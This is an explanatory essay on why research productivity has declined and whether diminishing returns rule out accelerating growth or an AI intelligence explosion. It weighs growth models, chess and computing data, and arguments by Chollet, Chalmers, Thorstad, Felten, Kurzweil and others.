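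The expansion of research may also have lowered the average ability of researchers. When research is a small profession, it can draw mainly on unusually talented people, but a larger one has to recruit more widely. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) used two American surveys to compare scientists and engineers born around 1960 with those born in the early 1980s. The younger group had lower and more varied scores on an aptitude test used by the US armed forces. Other workers showed no such change.

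Patent data provide similar evidence. Ekerdt and Wu grouped inventors by the decade of their first patent and found that, after allowing for differences between years, those who started in the 2010s received over 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. They caution that this could partly reflect experience. If the burden of knowledge means that inventors now take longer to become good, younger inventors may look less able than they will turn out to be.

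Bloom and colleagues argue that their method already allows for declining talent, because weaker researchers earn less and so count for less. This works only to the extent that pay reflects research ability, and Ekerdt and Wu conclude that a substantial part of the decline in research productivity still comes from selection, as research draws in less able workers. They regard this part as temporary, because the share of workers in research cannot rise forever, and once it levels off, selection should stop lowering average ability. In their model, selection has no effect on the long-run growth rate. It also affects only human researchers, since the thousandth copy of a program is as able as the first.

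The remaining explanation is that research is as productive as ever but the economy makes worse use of it. Teresa Fort and colleagues argue for this in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They linked census records of American firms to patents to count inventions directly instead of inferring them from growth. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the average firm's patents per dollar of research rose by 50% after 1977, though the data are too variable to rule out no change. Firms also produced three times as many "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning patents whose wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones.

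This doesn't contradict Ekerdt and Wu, who also found that newer inventors produce fewer breakthrough patents. They compared newer and older inventors within the same years, so a rise that affected everybody would not show up in their results.

If inventions have kept coming, something must be stopping them from raising productivity. The explanation in Asterisk is weaker competition. In an efficient market, firms with better methods take customers from the rest, and national productivity rises as those firms grow. Ryan Decker and colleagues found that American firms were improving on average as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates traced most of the decline in business dynamism to lagging firms that no longer catch up with the leaders. Fort and colleagues also found that a new patent adds less to a firm's stock-market value than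 it used to, which is consistent with inventions having become harder to profit from.

The weak point in this evidence is its use of patents to measure invention. American courts became friendlier to patent holders in the 1980s and later allowed many more patents on software, so a firm might file more patents without inventing more. The breakthrough measure helps, but it depends on the patents' wording, and a wave of computing patents may share new vocabulary without each being a great advance.

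The argument also covers only the later part of the decline, because the patent data begin in 1977. In Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy, research productivity fell about 24-fold between the 1930s and the 1980s, then 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. Weaker competition might explain much of the later fall.

This cause lies in the market for inventions, not in the problems or the researchers. AI would not automatically remove it, because machine-made inventions would still have to find buyers. But a laboratory that uses its own inventions to do better research does not have to wait for a market.

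Nobody has divided the decline precisely among these causes. Chips allow a rough check, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on which firm wins the most customers. Even on the generous assumptions that the average chip researcher in 2014 was only half as able as in 1971 and lost another 10% of a career to longer training, the 18-fold fall would shrink only to about eightfold. Harder problems, duplicated work and the drawbacks of specialisation would have to explain the rest.

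## Can growth stay exponential while returns diminish?

Technology can keep growing at a constant percentage rate while each researcher contributes less and less, as long as research effort grows fast enough. Economists use a simple equation to calculate the required rate. The equation also implies that diminishing returns will slow technological growth if research effort stops growing.

### The law of motion

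The equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. (He later worked with Bloom on measuring research productivity, and is not the Benjamin Jones who studied the burden of knowledge.) Economists call it a law of motion because it describes how technology changes over time:

growth rate of technology = δ × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, such as the number of researchers. A is the level of technology, which for a whole economy usually means TFP. The constant δ (delta) only sets the scale, and its value depends on the units of S and A.

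The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much researchers repeat each other's work. If λ is 1, there is no duplication, and twice as many researchers produce twice as much growth. If λ is 0.75, they produce only about 1.7 times as much (2^0.75).

The exponent β (beta) measures fishing-out, or how fast research gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, research never gets harder. Multiplying by A^(−β) means dividing by A^β, so if β is 1, doubling technology halves the growth that a given number of researchers can produce, and if β is 3, it cuts that growth to an eighth.

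Estimates of β vary widely between fields. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) uses measurements by Bloom and colleagues to estimate a β of about 3 for the whole American economy, 0.2 for computer chips, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. To keep growth at a constant rate, chip research needs only about 15% more researchers each time chip density doubles, while the whole economy needs eight times as many each time its technology doubles.

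These figures assume that λ is 1. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that the estimate for the whole economy drops from 3.1 to 2.4 if λ is 0.75, because duplication then accounts for part of the fall in research productivity.

The main growth models of the early 1990s, such as Paul Romer's, in effect set β to zero, which is the assumption of constant research productivity that Bloom and colleagues later tested. But Jones (1998) points out in *Growth* that those models imply an exponentially growing number of researchers would make the growth rate itself rise exponentially, and nothing like that happened in the twentieth century. Setting β above zero removes this implication. In the resulting theory, called semi-endogenous growth, growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model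 takes as given.

### What keeps growth steady

For the growth rate to stay constant, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. Suppose that research effort grows at a rate n and technology at a rate g. Then S^λ grows at λ × n and A^β grows at β × g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β.

If λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 4%/3, or about 1.33%, a year. These numbers are realistic, since Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015.

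Growth also tends to return to this rate. If technology temporarily grows faster, research gets harder faster than the number of researchers rises, and growth slows. Growth picks up if technology grows more slowly, because the number of researchers then rises faster than the difficulty of research.

The table compares three futures that all start with a technology level of 1 and growth of 1.33% a year. It uses continuous compounding.

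| Research effort | Effort after a century | Technology after a century | Growth rate by then | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4% a year | 55 | 3.8 | 1.33% | Exponential growth |
| Stays fixed | 1 | 1.7 | 0.27% | Ever slower growth, no ceiling |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.37 | 1.5 | 0.14% | Ceiling at 1.7 |

With growing effort, the average researcher's contribution to the growth rate falls 55-fold over the century, but growth doesn't slow at all.

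The other two results are easier to understand in terms of A³. With these values of λ and β, each year of work by today's number of researchers adds 0.04 to A³. A century of fixed effort raises A³ from 1 to 5, and A to about 1.7. By then, A's growth rate has fallen to a fifth of its starting value.

Technology has no ceiling in this case, because A³ will pass any number if the researchers work long enough. But progress becomes extremely slow. The first doubling of technology takes 175 years, the second takes 1,400, and each later doubling takes eight times as long as the one before.

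If effort shrinks by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work at today's level. Technology therefore never gets beyond the point that fixed effort would reach in a century, where A³ = 5.

The equation also implies that if research effort in the first future started growing by 8% a year instead of 4%, technology would be growing by about 2.35% a year within 25 years. The average researcher would then contribute only about a quarter as much to that rate as before the change.

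That requires more than seven times as many researchers after 25 years, and a larger acceleration requires far more. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress at the usual pace into a decade would require research effort to grow roughly 600-fold over that decade. No human workforce could grow that fast, but research effort might if technology could supply the researchers.

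### Five things that diminishing returns do not imply

In *Scientific stagnation*, Branwen lists five conclusions that do not follow from diminishing returns. The law of motion supports him on all five, but for some it also shows what else would have to be true for the conclusion to hold.

He first argues that diminishing returns do not rule out exponential curves. He writes that Moore's law can continue during a general stagnation, though he regards such exponentials as the early parts of S-curves that have yet to level off. Under the law of motion, however, technology can grow exponentially without ever leveling off, as long as research effort also keeps growing exponentially. The difficulty is that the number of human researchers cannot grow exponentially forever.

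Absolute numbers can also keep rising while returns diminish. Branwen gives the example of patents, whose number can go up every year if more people do research. In the model, any research raises the level of technology, but the amount added each year may still fall. On an index that starts at 100, the yearly addition grows from 1.3 points to about 5 over a century if research effort grows by 4% a year. If effort is fixed, the yearly addition drops to less than half a point.

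When β is below 1, as it is for chips, each researcher adds more in absolute terms as technology advances, but less in percentage terms. When β is above 1, as it seems to be for the economy as a whole, each researcher adds less in both absolute and percentage terms.

Living standards can also improve a great deal, and Branwen cites the internet as a major recent accomplishment. Even with a fixed number of researchers, technology in the model is 70% better after a century. Everybody can benefit from that improvement, because any number of people can use an idea at once. Jones observes that a million office workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once.

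Branwen's fourth point is that diminishing returns do not show that a specific technology, such as AI or nanotechnology, will never arrive or won't arrive by a certain date. The law of motion covers only the overall level of technology, so it can't predict particular inventions, but it does show how much timing depends on effort. In the three futures above, an invention that becomes possible once technology reaches twice its present level arrives after 52 years if effort grows, after 175 years if effort is fixed, and never if effort shrinks. A forecaster who knows only that returns are diminishing can't tell which of these cases will occur.

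Finally, Branwen says that stagnation need not be as dramatic as barbarians looting New York City. With fixed effort, growth in the model slows from 1.33% to 0.95% a year in the first decade, but the level of technology never falls. That slowdown is much smaller than the drop in American TFP growth after 2004, which few people outside economics noticed.

### Falling returns in expanding societies

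Some scholars have linked diminishing returns to the collapse of civilisations. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve their problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers and specialists, but that each addition eventually brings less benefit for its cost. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves in plunder, while later ones brought in less and left long frontiers to defend.

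Tainter thought falling returns make a society vulnerable, because it has few reserves left when a crisis comes. But returns can fall for a very long time before any collapse. Rome kept adding territory until AD 117, and its western empire lasted until the fifth century. Tainter also thought a society could postpone the trouble by finding a new source of energy, which amounts to finding more inputs.

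He saw the same pattern in modern medicine. Between 1930 and 1982, American health spending rose much faster than life expectancy, so each extra year of life cost more. But people lived about 15 years longer by the end of the period, so the falling return on spending would have been a very poor guide to whether health was improving.

The twentieth century as a whole is a similar case. Branwen's notes include a rough calculation by Benjamin Jones for the United States. Between 1900 and 2000, the number of workers who produce knowledge rose about 19-fold, while productivity, approximated by income per person, rose about sixfold. The average knowledge worker therefore added only about a third as much to productivity each year in 2000 as in 1900. Each worker's contribution to the percentage growth rate fell about 19-fold, because the calculation assumes steady growth of 1.8% a year.

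The numbers are crude, since income per person also rises with machinery and schooling. But antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers all arrived after 1900, even though the yield per worker fell this far. Somebody in 1900 who foresaw that fall would have been wrong to conclude that technology was nearly finished.

### What does follow

Branwen still takes the case against a Singularity seriously, because he suspects that most technologies improve slowly, while a few improve rapidly before leveling off in an S-curve. If so, forecasters should be less confident and give more weight to the possibility of long periods with almost no progress. His example is astronomy between the first century BC and the Renaissance. Historians would object that Ptolemy wrote his major work on astronomy in the second century AD, but the general warning is reasonable.

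But diminishing returns alone don't produce an S-curve with a ceiling. In the law of motion, technology has no ceiling as long as β is constant and effort doesn't shrink. A ceiling appears only if research becomes impossibly hard near some physical limit, or if effort declines for good. Someone who argues from S-curves therefore has to say which of these will happen, and whether early enough to prevent a Singularity.

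A firmer conclusion is that growth slows if effort stops growing, at a speed that depends on β. Suppose the steady growth rate is 1% a year, and a one-off rise in research effort lifts growth to 2%. Jones calculates that half the extra growth disappears within 14 years if β is 3, but only after 203 years if β is 0.2. A single large expansion of research can therefore raise growth briefly in one field and for a very long time in another.

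In the late 1990s, some economists tried to avoid the conclusion that fixed research effort means slower growth. In their models, a larger population creates more kinds of product, and the number of researchers working on each product stays the same. Growth can then continue without population growth. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population and research on each product never gets harder. The second condition conflicts with what Bloom and colleagues found for individual products.

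It also follows that nobody can extrapolate past growth without assuming that effort will keep growing. Jones gives a rough breakdown of American growth in income per person since the 1950s, which averaged about 2% a year:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Better use of people and resources, including less discrimination | 0.3 |
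| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Every source of growth in this table except population growth must eventually run out. Lifespan limits years of schooling, and the share of workers who do research can't exceed 100%. If these other sources ran out and the population kept growing by 1% a year, growth would drop from 2% a year to 0.3%. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between research and population depends on an assumed value for the returns to scale. The exact split doesn't change the general point that most of the growth came from changes that can't continue forever.

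One of these changes, the growth of research employment, may already be weakening. American research employment grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 but by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. If that slowdown were permanent, long-run growth would eventually fall by the same proportion, almost 40%. Most of the slowdown disappears when researchers in China and Russia are counted along with those in rich countries, but it is unclear how much of China's research advances the frontier and how much helps China catch up.

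The limits are also a long way off. Jones notes that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people, and that women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. On his assumptions, having seven times as many researchers would eventually raise living standards by about 90%. This one-time gain could be spread over a century or more. So the need for ever more researchers is a good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but not in any particular decade.

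### When the number of researchers falls

A shrinking population would bring the limit closer. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if the world's population declines instead of levelling off. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman. In the United Nations figures he uses, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.4 in Japan, and China's has since fallen to about 1.

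With a constant population, people keep finding new ideas and living standards rise without limit, although more and more slowly. But living standards approach a ceiling if the population shrinks by a steady percentage each year. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

Suppose that productivity is growing by 1% a year when the population begins to shrink by 1% a year. Jones calculates that income per person would end up only 60% to 90% higher than today if β is 2 or 3, and 170% higher if β is zero, meaning that research never gets harder. Income has a ceiling in both cases because a shrinking population will only ever do a finite amount of research, but diminishing returns make that ceiling much lower.

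A shrinking population could still supply a growing number of researchers for some decades if a larger share of people went into research. But that share cannot exceed 100%, so if only people do research, population decline must eventually slow growth.

The following table sets out what falling returns do and do not imply, assuming that β is constant and above zero.

| Inference from falling returns | Valid? | Reason |
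|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth must end | No | If effort grows at rate n, technology can grow steadily at λn/β |
| Growth cannot accelerate | No | Effort can grow faster than research gets harder |
| Technology is close to a ceiling | No | Even fixed effort raises technology without limit, though ever more slowly |
| A particular invention will never arrive | No | The law covers only the overall level of technology |
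| If effort stays fixed, growth slows towards zero | Yes | Research keeps getting harder and nothing makes up for it |
| Past growth will continue only if effort keeps growing | Yes | Rising effort is what offset the falling yield |
| If effort shrinks by a steady percentage, technology reaches a ceiling | Yes | Total future research is finite, which would impose a ceiling even if β were zero |
| A Singularity is unlikely | Not by itself | The conclusion also needs a limit on how fast research effort can grow |

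## Do exponential inputs buy only linear progress?

Under the law of motion, exponentially growing research effort produces exponentially growing technology, but some sceptics, including Chollet, think exponentially growing inputs bring only linear progress. If they are right, a self-improving AI would need exponentially growing resources just to advance at a steady pace.

### Chollet's model of science

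Chollet bases his claim of linear progress mostly on his reading of scientific history. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he estimates that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century. Yet in his view physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. A note he later added to the post cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries was more important. Such comparisons can show that newer discoveries seem no more important than older ones, but they don't measure how much any discovery added.

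Chollet ran a small simulation to explain the pattern. In it, a field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort each and choose whichever remaining discoveries give the most impact. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

These scores don't fit the exponential decline Chollet describes. An exponential decline takes away the same proportion at every step, so the third researcher would have scored about 120. The field also has a fixed number of discoveries, which guarantees that they run out. Chollet acknowledges that an unlimited supply would make progress proportional to effort, and that he chose random values because he had no data.

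His model of a self-improving AI has a similar ceiling. The AI works faster in proportion to what it has already learned, but each discovery adds less than the one before. If each adds 1% less, the AI's total knowledge can never exceed 100 times the value of its first discovery. But its progress speeds up until it has half of that total, when it is advancing about 25 times as fast as at the start, and then slows down.

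Chollet's model produces an S-curve, and he accepts that progress might look exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to make. Whether the AI stagnates before or after transforming the world depends on the level at which the curve flattens, which the model doesn't estimate.

### Computing power in five fields

Thorstad similarly claims that intelligence grows more slowly than the processing speed and memory behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

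His main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compiles records of computing power and performance in five fields. The first two rows use Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength in chess.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
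| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts | A third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by roughly the same amount, so exponential growth in computing power brings linear gains. In chess, for example, if each player always had ten possible moves, a program would have to examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead, so each extra move would take ten times as much computing.

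Further gains soon require enormous amounts of computing power. The average error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. At a third of a degree per tenfold increase in computing power, halving the remaining error would take roughly 30,000 times as much. Thompson and colleagues point out that such gains were affordable mainly because computing kept getting cheaper.

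The evidence is strongest for chess. It covers programs from 1957 to 2019, and the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had estimated a similar gain of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed. The protein result rests on only five systems. The oil result comes from a single company, BP, and depends on a second estimate, that successful wells became harder to find by 14 percentage points a year. Protein scores and drilling success rates also cannot exceed 100%, so neither could have grown exponentially for long.

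Thompson and colleagues also fitted the same data with a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power raises performance by a fixed percentage. It explained a similar share of the variation in most fields. Under a power law, exponential growth in computing power brings exponential growth in performance, but very slowly. In chess, performance rises about 12% for each tenfold increase in computing power. The data are therefore stronger evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of linear progress.

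Hardware was only one of the inputs. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. A self-improving AI would presumably work on its software too. But counting software improvements doesn't make chess progress any less linear. Felten observes on the CITP blog that chess algorithms also improved exponentially, while ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years.

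### Linear on which scale?

Whether chess programs improved linearly depends on the units. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to take 64% of the score in a match. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and one rated 800 points higher a hundred times as much. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

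In data from Thompson and colleagues, chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year, so their odds against an opponent of fixed strength grew by about 24% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplied those odds by about four.

Felten answers this objection in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agrees that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse, by changing the scale. But he considers Elo more natural, because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI and the US Chess Federation's skill classes are spaced evenly, 200 points apart. These are good reasons to use Elo for sorting human players, but they don't show that 200 points represent the same gain in intelligence at every level.

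When a reader objected that chess results can only put players in order, Felten replied that this was arguably right for chess, but that error rate is a natural measure for many other tasks. Error rates have a similar problem, because the size of an improvement depends on whether you measure single steps or whole jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets 90% of steps right almost never finishes. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. An improvement of about ten percentage points per step therefore raises the completion rate from almost zero to 90%. In a later post on Freedom to Tinker (2018), Felten describes a simple model in which nearly all the value of better performance arrives within one interval.

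Thorstad invites defenders of the Singularity to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially. One candidate is the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, which the research organisation METR measures by how long a skilled person would need. This length has doubled every few months in recent years. But its logarithm has risen roughly linearly, so the choice of scale matters here too. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature.

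Calling growth in intelligence "linear" or "exponential" therefore means little unless the score is tied to an outcome that matters. For an intelligence explosion, that outcome is how quickly a machine can design better machines. Felten calculates that if machine design were like chess, so that exponential gains in intelligence brought only linear gains in design ability, intelligence would grow like T × log(T), where T is time. That is barely faster than linear growth.

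The next table extends his example. Every tenfold rise in a machine's intelligence adds 242 points to its score, as a tenfold rise in computing power does in chess. The three rows differ only in how the score affects design speed, which is the amount of intelligence the machine can add per year.

| Effect of the score on design speed | Increase in speed when intelligence rises 1,000-fold | Resulting growth |
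|---|---|---|
| Speed is proportional to the score, starting from 1,000 points | 1.7-fold | Barely faster than linear |
| Every 400 points multiply speed by 10 | 65-fold | Faster than linear, but at a falling percentage rate |
| Every 400 points multiply speed by 100 | about 4,300-fold | Hyperbolic |

A graph of the score against intelligence would look the same in all three cases. In the middle row, as with the odds of winning at chess, performance grows exponentially when the input does, but there is still no explosion because design speed grows more slowly than intelligence. In the last row, design speed grows faster than intelligence. If later improvements are also harder to find, an explosion requires the score to raise design speed even more. We can't tell from chess ratings which row is right, because playing chess and designing machines are different skills.

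### Alexander's default

The blogger Scott Alexander argues on Slate Star Codex that we should have expected constant progress from exponentially growing inputs. He was responding to the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity has fallen, and he argues that progress in proportion to inputs would have strange results. American economic growth was about 2% a year in 1930, and research effort has since risen about 25-fold. If growth had risen in proportion, it would now be 50% a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018. By the same reasoning, if ten founders of psychology produced ten revolutionary insights in a generation, today's hundred thousand psychologists should produce a hundred thousand.

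When Alexander calls progress constant, he often means exponential growth at a constant rate, as in the density of computer chips. His examples therefore give little support to Chollet's claim that progress is linear. They mainly show that growth rates have not risen along with the number of researchers.

Alexander uses this default to reject explanations that apply only to modern universities, such as endless grant applications. He finds the same pattern as far back as ancient Greece, and even in marathon running, so he thinks the most likely cause is that people make the easy discoveries first. He admits that his default is not an explanation.

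His examples also only rule out growth in full proportion to effort. If growth had risen with the square root of effort, it would now be 10% a year, which is much less absurd but didn't happen either. The law of motion accounts for this case too, because under it growth normally stays steady while effort expands at its usual pace. But it also predicts that growth would speed up if effort expanded much faster. Alexander notes that AI systems may eventually supply the researchers that a growing research effort needs.

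### The proportionality thesis

By contrast, Chalmers defends a proportionality thesis in *The Singularity* (2010), which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor that is at least another 10% more intelligent. At 10% per generation, intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level after 73 generations.

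Chalmers recognises that the thesis could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total gain of about 21%. If each gain is instead 99% as large as the one before (10%, then 9.9%, then 9.8%), intelligence still reaches a thousand times its starting level after about 125 generations and levels off at roughly 17,000 times. The thesis is false in both cases, but only the faster decline prevents an enormous increase.

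To support the thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their abilities was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone doesn't help, because Turing was probably much better at design than his contemporaries, and it isn't clear that his machines could design anything.

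Both objections seem right, and they leave little support for the claim that the proportionality thesis always holds. But an intelligence explosion only requires the thesis to hold for long enough. Thorstad's evidence also has the weakness he finds in the Turing example, since chess ratings and weather forecasts don't measure design ability either. A better test would give AI systems actual research tasks and measure how much faster their successors improve.

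### The argument from computational complexity

Felten also has a more theoretical reason to expect steeply diminishing returns. Computational complexity theory studies how much more computing a problem needs as it gets larger. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. If a method of solving it takes twice as long for each added city, a computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time. Felten finds it very plausible that designing better machines is difficult in a similar way, though he says nobody can know for sure.

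The writer Ramez Naam gives a milder example, in which the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as its human designers could then design one only 1.4 times as intelligent as the humans, and so less intelligent than itself. Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the machine could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor. Naam's calculation also treats each design as a fresh start with a fixed amount of computing, but real researchers improve on existing designs and can buy more computers.

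Branwen's broader objection is that complexity results often concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, which people rarely need. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Designing a better machine seems closer to finding a good route than to finding the shortest one, because the new machine only has to improve on the old one.

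He adds that complexity theory ignores constant factors such as hardware speed, where machines may have a large advantage. How much this helps depends on the problem. A thousandfold advantage lets a machine handle only about ten more cities if the work doubles with each added city, but about 32 times as many if the work grows with the square of the number of cities.

Branwen thinks even a small improvement can have large consequences. A human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, but humans, unlike cats, reshaped the planet. He also compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak, rated 2882, to a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The program should score about 94% in single games but win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

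These examples are good evidence that a modest lead in intelligence could give machines great power over people, but much weaker evidence that research would accelerate. A chess program only needs to play slightly better than its opponent to win, but a scientific problem doesn't get easier because other researchers are slightly worse at solving it.

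## Has the slowdown broken the historical trend?

Growth sped up for thousands of years, and some people expect a Singularity because they think it will keep speeding up. A plateau counts against this argument more directly than against other arguments for a Singularity.

### Kurzweil's charts

Kurzweil set out his "law of accelerating returns" in a 2001 essay and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that technological progress speeds up because people use the tools of one stage to build those of the next, and because successful technologies attract more money. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

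One of Kurzweil's charts shows how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy since 1900. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points curve upwards even on this scale, as computing moves from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He estimates that the doubling time shrank from three years early in the century to one year at its end.

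The doubling time has not kept shrinking. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that graphics processors' computing power per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. That is very fast, a sixteenfold gain per decade, but doubling every year would have brought a thousandfold gain.

Another chart covers the whole history of life. Kurzweil took lists of milestones, from the first cells to the personal computer, and plotted how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. When both axes are logarithmic, the points fall roughly along a straight line, with the intervals getting shorter towards the present.

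A bias toward recent events could produce the same line. Suppose somebody lists events from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, because recent events are easier to remember and seem more important. Each interval between events is a tenth of the one before, and the intervals shrink toward zero at the time of writing. Someone with the same bias in 1900 would have found a Singularity in 1900. Kurzweil answered this objection by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, which agree fairly well. But nearly all the lists come from people living in the same period, who probably share the bias.

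Even a reliable trend in computing would not make other technologies improve at the same pace. In 2009, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter about him, Kurzweil claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. No technology could do this by 2024. Drug research had become less productive over decades in which computing improved enormously.

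### Infinity on 13 November 2026

The most famous extrapolation of this kind used population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve:

population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted world population to a curve in which each doubling takes about half the time left before a fixed date, when population becomes infinite. The best fit put that date at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. Von Foerster and his coauthors chose Friday 13 November as a joke, since it was his birthday.

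They preferred this curve to an S-curve because people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and cooperate. The flies compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. Cooperation in effect makes humanity a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at keeping its members alive, and the growth rate would rise with the number of people.

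The curve fitted the past well, with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used it to predict doomsday to within 30 years. They also noted that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation, but that 4% was a share of calendar time. The formula predicts infinitely many population doublings in the 68 years between that observation and doomsday, but only finitely many in all the history they used to test it.

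World population grew fastest in 1968, at 2.1% a year. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday in 2026. By then, though, it was growing by about 1.5% a year, while the formula required 3%. The formula gives 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. By 2026, the population had reached only a little over 8 billion.

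*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) shows the break by plotting one divided by population over time. If population grows hyperbolically, this value falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singular date. Modern data follow a nearly straight line from 1800 to 2000 that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it.

Yakovenko then fits a new curve, on which population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The curve already looks wrong, because population was 8.06 billion in 2023 by his own data, and growth of around 70 million a year would take it past his peak by 2026. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

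### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives an economic mechanism for the hyperbola. More people have more ideas, because each person has some chance of inventing something, and everybody can use each invention. Better technology produces more food, and for most of history more food meant more surviving children, who went on to have ideas too.

Some evidence supports the step from more food to more children. Ashraf and Galor (2011) found that in the centuries up to 1500, societies with better technology had denser populations but not measurably higher incomes per head, so almost all of the gains went into population growth.

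In Kremer's simplest model, population's growth rate is proportional to its size. His figures fit this well for recent centuries. Between 1800 and 1960, world population rose 3.4-fold, from 900 million to about 3 billion, and its growth rate rose 3.5-fold, from 0.58% to 2.0% a year. The fit is looser for earlier centuries. Between AD 1 and 1800, population rose about fivefold, while its growth rate rose about tenfold.

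Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the most populous, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The model predicts this order, but with so few regions, other differences could also explain it, such as which animals people could domesticate.

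The simplest model assumes that research never gets harder, but the loop can still accelerate growth with some diminishing returns. Suppose land accounts for a third of production. If the population doubles, technology needs to be only 26% better to keep incomes unchanged, because the additional people also work. If β is 1, research becomes 26% harder while the number of potential inventors doubles, so the population growth rate still rises by a factor of about 1.6. If β is 3, research becomes twice as hard, the two effects cancel, and population grows at a constant exponential rate. If land's share is smaller, growth can accelerate even with a larger β. Diminishing returns and accelerating growth could therefore have coexisted for thousands of years.

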